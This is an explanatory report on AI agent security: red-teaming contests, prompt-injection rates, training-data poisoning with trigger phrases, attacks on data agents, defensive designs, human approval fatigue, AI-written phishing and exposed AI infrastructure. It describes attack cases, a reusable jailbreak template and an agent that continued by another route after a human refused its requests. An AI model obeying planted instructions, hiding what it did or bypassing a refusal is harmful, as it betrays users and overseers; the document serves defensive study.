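Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public red-teaming competition up to 2025. For a month that spring, almost 2,000 people competed for 171,800 dollars by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one scenario, the developer had told a shopping agent in its instructions that its user was 14 years old, and the contestant had to get the agent to buy a gun. Contestants did not know which model they faced, but they saw its response at once and could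 try again.

They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4 percent) worked. Every model failed in every scenario at some point. Zou and colleagues also counted successes per user session, which gives higher rates. Typing to the agent directly worked in 5.7 percent of sessions, while planting text in something the agent would read worked in 27.1 percent. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, direct attacks worked in 4.2 percent of sessions and planted text in 36.8 percent. The wholesaler's purchasing assistant is exposed mainly to planted text, since its attackers write e-mails and web pages.

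The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single query caused a violation in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten queries, most models had failed in nearly all of them. Each attack had already worked against at least one model, so the figures describe an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks rather than a beginner.

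A smaller successor, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), focused on planted text. It also required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack, a condition that matters a great deal in practice. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text hidden in a marketing e-mail makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

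The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with those of the 2025 contest, because the scenarios, the models and the definition of success were all different. Running the same attacks on two generations of one model is a better way to measure progress. Of 2,679 attacks saved from the contest, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Selection may explain part of that drop, since some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on the older model.

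A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 got similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but contestants succeeded about half as often against Kimi K2 as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that beat strong models also transferred unusually well to other models. The 44 saved attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, but none of those that beat the weak model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

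### How attempts add up

A success rate of 1 percent sounds low until the attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n)=1-(1-p)^n .$$

| Attempts at 1 percent each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 459 | 99.0% |

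A supplier who sends the purchasing assistant one manipulative e-mail a week would pass the halfway mark after 16 months.

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the average of 1 percent arises because one situation in ten is vulnerable, with a 10 percent chance per attempt, and the other nine are safe. A hundred attempts in a randomly chosen situation then succeed with a chance of only about 10 percent, since persistence achieves nothing in the safe ones. The contest data look somewhat like this. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or 324 per scenario on average. With an independent chance of 0.5 percent each time, contestants should have beaten it in about 30 scenarios. They beat it in 13. (They did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap.)

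Anthropic's November 2025 system card for the same model also shows this pattern. Of the strong attacks compiled by the contest organiser Gray Swan, 4.7 percent succeeded with one try, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the figures would be 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after a hundred.

Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker starts with a 1 percent chance per try but learns after 20 tries how to reach 5 percent, the chance of success within 100 tries is 98.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent without learning. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models rose more steeply between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a method that worked and others reused it.

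The contest rate also understates how often an attack works once it has been found. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5 percent rate for Opus 4.5, or around 200 attempts per success, therefore mostly measures how hard it is to find suitable wording. An attacker can do that search privately on their own account, then send out a text that works far more often than one time in 200, at least against agents whose context resembles the one they practised on.

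### Motive, frequency and permissions

Contestants need no motive beyond the prize and the fun of winning. Nasr and colleagues paid 200 dollars for the shortest successful text in each challenge, whether or not a criminal could have made money from it. Laboratory researchers can therefore find attacks that no criminal would bother to use, and they have no way to tell these from the profitable ones.

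Success rates also don't measure how often attacks happen. The organisers decide the number of attempts and how much the attackers know. In the 2026 contest, participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. By contrast, someone who e-mails the wholesaler has to guess the purchasing assistant's instructions and tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn, not as real-world frequencies.

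These tests also don't reproduce the permissions an agent has in real use. Their tools are mostly simulated, so a "payment" moves no money and no bank reverses it. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they thought them relatively unrealistic for agents in 2025, but the purchasing assistant does that kind of work. Its real exposure depends on the 5,000-dollar limit, the clerk's attention and whatever else the wholesaler has connected, none of which is included in a test of the model alone.

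### Poisoned training data and planted records

Raff and colleagues considered poisoning unrealistic for most companies, partly because an attacker would have to alter a lot of data. An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025, weakens that argument for models trained on the open web. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid documents in the training data that contained a piece of ordinary text, a short trigger phrase and then random words. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever they encountered the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

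With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, but 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the number would have risen from 250 for the smallest model to about 5,400 for the largest. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern when the data was poisoned during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an already trained model to a task.

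An attacker may need more documents to make a model quietly favour one supplier, or approve payments on a signal, than to make it produce gibberish. The experiment also does not show whether the number also stays constant for much larger models. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, and their effect has to last through any later training by the developer.

An attacker who can write to the records an agent consults can attack it without touching its training. *Data Agents Under Attack* tests this with data agents, which answer business questions by querying databases and running code. The study covers four open-source systems and two commercial cloud services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery. The attackers can upload data or type questions, but they can't change the model, the software or the access rules. The researchers built 14 techniques to make the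 agents do something unauthorised, give wrong answers or waste resources, and found substantial weaknesses across the systems.

In one example, an attack produces a wrong answer without any instruction that looks hostile. An analyst asks an agent for total revenue. The database contains an instruction to use the amounts as stored, but a planted file contains one to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule for choosing between them, follows the file, and reports $3 million instead of the correct $2 million. Recording only success or failure would miss the size of the error, so the study also records how far the answer is off.

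An attacker can waste a database's resources by planting relatively few rows. When a database joins two tables, it pairs each row in one with every matching row in the other. If an attacker gives 1,000 rows in each table the same key, the result has a million rows, even though the query is valid and breaks no access rule. Access rules also may not stop someone from asking a series of permitted questions whose answers together reveal a secret, because each query is checked separately.

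### Training agents on more attacks

Developers commonly run automatic attack tools against their own agent, collect every planted text that works, and train the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues found a case where training on more attacks made the agent less resistant.

The researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attack texts, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could rewrite their text around 250 times per task. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards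 the agent for finishing the user's job without obeying the planted text, and imitation of recorded correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
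| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

He and colleagues suggest that RL-Hammer and PISmith get stuck repeating a few tricks. Once PISmith finds one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by using the same trick everywhere. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it is based on wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these attacks may therefore learn about only a handful of tricks. To check this, the team had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into basic strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

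The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that a larger collection does harm. Three of the four comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those favours the larger collection. The two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 texts), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of quantity. The case for harm rests almost entirely on the 19 against 11 in the top row. "Easier to hijack" also means easier than the other trained agent. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B on them, so even the worse of the two Qwen agents had probably gained some resistance from training.

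The experiment does establish that an attack tool's success rate is a poor guide to its value for training defences. PISmith is a strong attack tool. *Climbing the Hill (2026)*, a study of attacks on leading models, cites a 95 percent first-try success rate for it against GPT-5-nano and uses it unchanged, varying only the models it is trained against. A vendor who advertises an agent hardened against thousands of successful attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks use.

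Training an agent to resist attacks can also make it finish fewer ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40 percent of them before training and only about 16 percent after training by imitation, so some of its apparent resistance may come from abandoning tasks. PIPETTE, the team's own method, rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B finished 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent. Attackers who kept rewriting their texts still hijacked up to four of the 40 tasks on the three models tested.

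### Designs that do not rely on the model's judgement

CaMeL plans an agent's actions before any untrusted text can influence them. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The guarantee therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. The reduction was far larger in the version that Foerster and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

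How much a defence appears to reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the tasks in the test. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks overrate designs that isolate or ignore outside text, because the user's request in these benchmarks already specifies everything the agent has to do. Their benchmark, AgentPI, has five types of task in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file or choosing between two actions according to a condition.

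Tests of eight defences on AgentPI measured attack success, completed tasks, and the time and computing used. None of the defences combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Those that control what an agent may execute could set firm limits, but they either took up to three times the resources of an unprotected agent to run or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Text filters were quick but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

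A single success rate also conceals which part of a system did the protecting. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded everything that passed between agent programs and their models, and sorted each attack into one of four outcomes:

- The model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task.
- The model begins the harmful part and then stops by itself.
- The model goes through with it, but the agent's software blocks the action.
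- The attack succeeds.

In Han's tests, an attacking agent sent the target agent an apparently legitimate task to get it to install a program that would report back to the attacker. Han tried this on three agent programs, each with five models, for a corpus of 1,000 cases.

A hypothetical example shows why the method is useful. Suppose two agents each face 100 attacks, and ten succeed against each. The first agent's model refuses 88 and its software blocks two. The second agent's model refuses 40 and its software blocks 50. Both have an attack success rate of 10 percent, but the first needs better software and the second needs a better model. The first agent's software stopped only two of the 12 attacks that got past the model, so a new trick that fools the model would leave the agent badly exposed. The second agent's software stopped 50 of the 60 that got past its model. Han's "interception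 rate" divides by all 100 attacks, which makes the software look worse whenever the model refuses more. The share of attacks that the software stops after the model has failed is more useful.

Han noticed that models refused much more often inside one agent program, Hermes, than inside two others, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Further experiments suggested that labels explained the difference. When the software marked incoming text with its origin and how far to trust it, the models recognised malicious content much more often. Software outside the model can therefore improve the model's judgement, which makes it even harder to say which of the two is the weak point. But Spotlighting, a related idea, failed under adaptive attack. Han designed the study's attack to produce a mixture of all four outcomes, not to be as strong as possible, so the labels may help less against an attacker who writes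 with them in mind.

### Traps for attacking agents

Criminals can use agents too, and those agents have the same weakness. In October 2026, the security company Tracebit published *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a test of planted text as a defence. Attacking agents run by seven models started with limited permissions in an Amazon cloud account that contained real vulnerabilities. They had two hours to steal data, run code or gain more rights. Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap, separately and together.

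Some of the traps waste the attacker's time. One offers encrypted files that take effort to crack, and another is a password-recovery service that responds slowly. In one run, the model GLM encountered 825 pages assembled from the same six fragments. Another trap is a fake security report that describes the real targets as decoys. Some agents acted on it and left exploitable systems alone.

*'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that traps cut attack success by up to 91 percent and raised the cost of a successful attack by up to 23-fold. These figures come from a company that sells such traps, and the results were uneven. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra spent nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives, but it reached its objectives sooner when it found the fake report.

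The rise in cost may matter less than it sounds. If the model's computing costs five dollars per successful break-in, a 23-fold increase brings it to 115 dollars, which is still trivial next to the value of a company's data. The delay probably helps defenders more, because each trap can also raise an alarm and give them time to shut the intruder out. A criminal who has read about the traps can instruct the agent to treat convenient reports as unreliable and abandon slow services, though an agent that treats everything it reads as unreliable will also miss real openings. The defender's own maintenance agents may also come across the fake report and treat it as true.

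## Experiments on the people who supervise and use AI systems

Most tests of agents leave out the person who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. The wholesaler relies on its clerk to stop bad payments above 5,000 dollars, and several designs for containing a fooled model also end by asking a human to decide. In experiments, people in this role often approve things they should reject.

### How people become entry points

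An attacker who reaches people through an agent's output benefits from automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without enough checking. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, when she argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) add in *Are You Sure?* that someone who opens a stranger's e-mail has reason to wonder whether it is safe, while someone who has delegated a job mainly wants to know whether it is done.

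Another mechanism is habituation, in which people stop reading a warning they have seen many times. With agents, this is called approval fatigue. Some users give up on approvals altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

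Even an attentive person may see too little in an approval prompt to judge the request. In 31 of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products are of this kind and show a raw command on a single line.

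### Approving an agent's actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the permission prompt matters. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

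The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
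| The same, plus the user's instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, linked together and summed up as one consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of summarizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the summary lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the summary or the log. Better screens also take more time. A clerk with 200 approvals a day would spend just under an hour on them with the shortest prompt and almost two hours with the best one.

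People outside the software industry did about as badly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions. When a model let routine actions through and people reviewed only the other ten, they blocked 53.9 percent.

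A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the system had already screened the requests, but the study can't establish this. Yan also recruited some people only for this group, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88 percent of the people who were asked about every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would want it to do.

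Bad requests were very common in both experiments, which probably kept people on their guard, whereas a clerk may see one false invoice in months. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company ran on its coding agent, Claude Code, that is closer to the clerk's situation. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a practice coding project without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for that decline, although testers who clicked through everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

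Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. Still, a product that depends on human review has to work for people who are bored and in a hurry, and these testers probably represented them reasonably well.

Anthropic also publishes usage data from ordinary customers, collected outside any experiment. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Neither number shows that people approve dangerous commands, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, which is stronger evidence that they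 don't approve everything automatically, though they may often reject a plan because they want a different feature. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

### Working with a compromised agent

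An agent under an attacker's influence may give its user a bad answer without ever asking for approval. Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each of them complete three of nine office or everyday tasks with an agent. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. In one task, a tampered tool description made an AI travel agent inflate a competitor's price so that its user would choose a particular vendor. A dishonest seller might try something very similar with the purchasing assistant.

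Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent said yes or were unsure, compared with 20 percent of those who saw a small warning with every answer and 25 percent of those who were interrupted by a dialog box at a suspicious output. Across the study, 75.3 percent had felt confident before the tasks that they could spot problems with AI, but only 2.7 percent correctly identified an attack.

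The stronger warnings probably helped, but it is unclear how much. No participant worked with an honest agent, so some of those who reported something unusual might have said the same about a clean task. The paper also gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, about 100 people per group in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Li and colleagues emphasize an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other users. With the general disclaimer, the rates were 6.8 and 9.6 percent, a gap too small to support that claim, though the result does suggest that technical knowledge gives little protection.

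### Phishing written by AI

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors these messages to the target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared spear phishing e-mails written by AI with ones written by human experts and with a control. The researchers recruited 101 people around university campuses, told them to expect targeted marketing e-mails and divided them at random into four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 12 percent clicked. The click rate was 54 percent for e-mails by human experts, 54 percent for e-mails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56 percent for AI e-mails with some human editing.

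With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54 percent means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 35 to 73 percent. The comparison with spam can't separate the effect of machine writing from that of personalization, because the AI e-mails were both written by a machine and fitted to the reader's interests. The experts sent the same research invitation to everyone in their group, so the AI matched a good general message, not an individually tailored one.

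Larger trials separate these effects better. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on about 9,000 employees of a large public university, using messages that appeared to come from inside the organisation. AI-written messages worked about as well as human-written ones. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test e-mails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's awareness programme. Their software searched the web for each address, and language models turned the results into a profile and wrote an e-mail to fit it. The click rate was 3.9 percent for generic phishing, whether a human or a model had written it, 10.0 percent for AI-personalised e-mails and 24.2 percent for human-personalised ones.

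So personalisation did most of the work, and humans were still much better at it. That gap may have shrunk or closed since, because the team used freely available models on its own computers and made little effort to tune them. But attackers care about the cost of a click more than about the click rate. The AI e-mails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Heiding's team needed about 34 minutes to research and write one tailored e-mail by hand. At a wage of 20 dollars an hour and a 24.2 percent click rate, each click would cost about 47 dollars, more than 150 times as much. (This combines figures from two different trials, and a click is not yet a theft.)

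A phishing success rate can look quite different when counted per person rather than per e-mail. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-written phishing fooled 11 percent of 108 senior volunteers. Of the 268 e-mails these people received, 12 worked, or 4.5 percent. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether human-written e-mails would have worked better or worse. Volunteers who know they are in a study of e-mail may also be warier than usual.

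### What phishing training achieves

Organizations usually respond to phishing by training staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated such training with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. For eight months in 2023, the employees received simulated phishing e-mails in their work inboxes about once a month. Clicking a link took employees in the four training groups to a lesson and those in the control group to an error page.

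Training lowered the average failure rate by just 2 percent, and how recently someone had completed the annual security course made no detectable difference. The e-mail's content mattered far more. Only 1 or 2 percent of recipients fell for some lures, while more than 30 percent fell for others. A company that compares click rates before and after a course could therefore easily credit the training for a drop caused by a less convincing e-mail.

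Most employees got very little training from the programme. Only those who clicked on a lure saw a lesson, about 10 percent in a typical month, and they closed more than half of the lessons within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Over the whole period, more than 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, close to the 57 percent expected if each had eight independent 10 percent chances of clicking. This suggests that clicking isn't confined to a few careless people whom a company could identify and train. Ho and colleagues also found that avoiding one lure was a poor predictor of avoiding the next, so the wholesaler should expect its clerk to click on one eventually.

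### Programmers with AI assistants

Programmers are entry points too, since a flaw they accept from an assistant ends up in a product that others use. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence of harm, a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people of varied experience solved five security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

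That assistant was an early OpenAI model, far weaker than current ones. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found a smaller difference. Forty-four professional developers solved tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. This is weak evidence that assistants are harmless, because when every solution falls short of full security, that measure can't show whether the ones written with Copilot were less secure. Part of the problem may be what people ask for. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone requests them.

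Programmers who use coding agents write less code themselves and check more of the agent's. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

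In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking of their own, but often their checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people's checks did produce evidence of the error, but they misread it.

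Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation. The overall rate also depends on which errors the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest. None of the errors was itself a security flaw. A missing permission check would probably be at least as hard to notice, because software without one still carries out every request its users make.

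### Whether a human in the loop shrinks the attack surface

A clerk who can only reject payments cannot make a given list of payments more dangerous, so in this narrow sense a human in the loop always shrinks the attack surface. Even a clerk who stops one false invoice in ten leaves the wholesaler slightly better off, ignoring wages and delays.

But companies rarely leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the purchasing assistant could at first pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars, and the wholesaler then raises the limit to 20,000 because the clerk must approve each payment. If the clerk approves 55 percent of false invoices, like Hossain's volunteers with the shortest prompt, a false invoice for the maximum now costs the wholesaler 11,000 dollars on average instead of 5,000. With the best of the four screens, the average is 4,840 dollars, so the screen would roughly restore the protection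 that the old limit gave without any review. Attackers can also target the clerk's mailbox and login, and an approved payment looks legitimate to anyone who examines the records later.

Human review does work in some settings. In *VerificAgent* (2025), researchers made 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory, such as one never to ask before deleting old versions of files. Thirteen got past two automatic filters, and human reviewers removed all 13. That is a small sample, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of such rules would catch all 13 about one time in 18. The job also suited people well, because they were reading short rules in plain language and had no task of their own to finish. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which participants used manipulative websites both alone and while overseeing an agent, offers some further support. Hossain and colleagues summarise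 the result as mixed: oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added mental load.

Anthropic's experiment gives a more direct estimate of how much a tired human reviewer adds to an automatic one. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Humans caught 6 of those it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. This suggests that the human reviewer raises the share of dangerous commands stopped by about half a percentage point. I would expect a reviewer who sees three unusual requests a day to add much more, but these figures don't measure that.

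### Designs that help

The most common advice is to reduce the number of requests, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Yan's study, people who answered 10 requests did no better than people who answered 18. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, and in Anthropic's test the worst results came after 50 requests. Cutting routine requests probably matters most for people who use an agent all day.

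Anthropic uses a classifier to decide which questions are routine. It examines the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, which might mislead it. In an earlier test, it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Attackers could also try to fool the classifier, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

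When a request reaches a person, it should contain the original instruction, the exact action and the origin of the data. For the clerk, that might mean a note that the bank account on an invoice is new and came from an e-mail. Ordinary software has to assemble this information from its own records, because a compromised agent could write a falsely reassuring summary. Hossain's team built such a monitor, and it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations in a separate test without human participants, so a reviewer who relies on it may never learn of the violations it misses.

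Limits on permissions apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. When the same monitor blocked suspicious actions automatically, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent. A person's refusal needs to be enforced in the same way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

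Confirming a request through a second channel means checking it by a path the attacker is unlikely to control. The clerk could phone a supplier about a new bank account, using the number in the wholesaler's register rather than the one on the invoice. Sending the approval request to a different app is weaker if the app displays the same text from the same agent. The logic is sound, but none of the trials above tested it. The nearest thing to evidence is an anecdote from Heiding and Lermen's interviews. An 85-year-old retired physician who had clicked on one of their e-mails said that a real phishing scam had recently come close to taking his money, but his bank declined the transaction.

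## Scans of exposed AI infrastructure and studies of its supply chain

An attacker who takes over the server that runs an agent doesn't have to fool the model or an employee. A deployed model depends on many layers of software that most users never see. Researchers examine these layers by scanning the internet for machines that accept requests from anyone and by reading published code. They have found many weaknesses, mostly of old kinds that have little to do with machine learning.

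### The layers under a deployed model

Suppose the wholesaler runs its purchasing assistant on its own machines. The lowest layer consists of the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, and the drivers that let programs use them. Programs often share a chip, so a typical flaw lets one program read another's data. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits described such a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, in graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data that another had left in the chip's local memory, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers.

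Model-serving software loads a model's weights and answers requests. Ollama, a popular free example, runs models on the user's own hardware. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let a stranger send three requests and read the server's memory, which can contain secret keys and other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx (2026), the fix had been available since February, but many operators didn't realise they should install it because the release notes had not labelled it a security update.

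Langflow is a popular orchestration framework, which is ready-made software for connecting a model to its tools and data. Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, reports a flaw in the function that checks users' code. An attacker could exploit it to run code on the server without a login.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as a search of an order database, to the agents that connect to it. The typical flaw is that anyone can connect. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an MCP server where anyone could have looked up more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records, with names, phone numbers and addresses,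 without a login.

A vector database stores documents as lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning. Old types of flaws appear in the code that connects such databases to agents. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, count more than 17 variants of SQL injection in the database modules of one framework, LlamaIndex.

The remaining two layers are models and code libraries made by other people. Model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute model files, some of which can run code when a program opens them. Package registries such as PyPI distribute code libraries, and an attacker can publish a harmful one there under a name that an AI coding assistant has invented.

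### Servers that answer strangers

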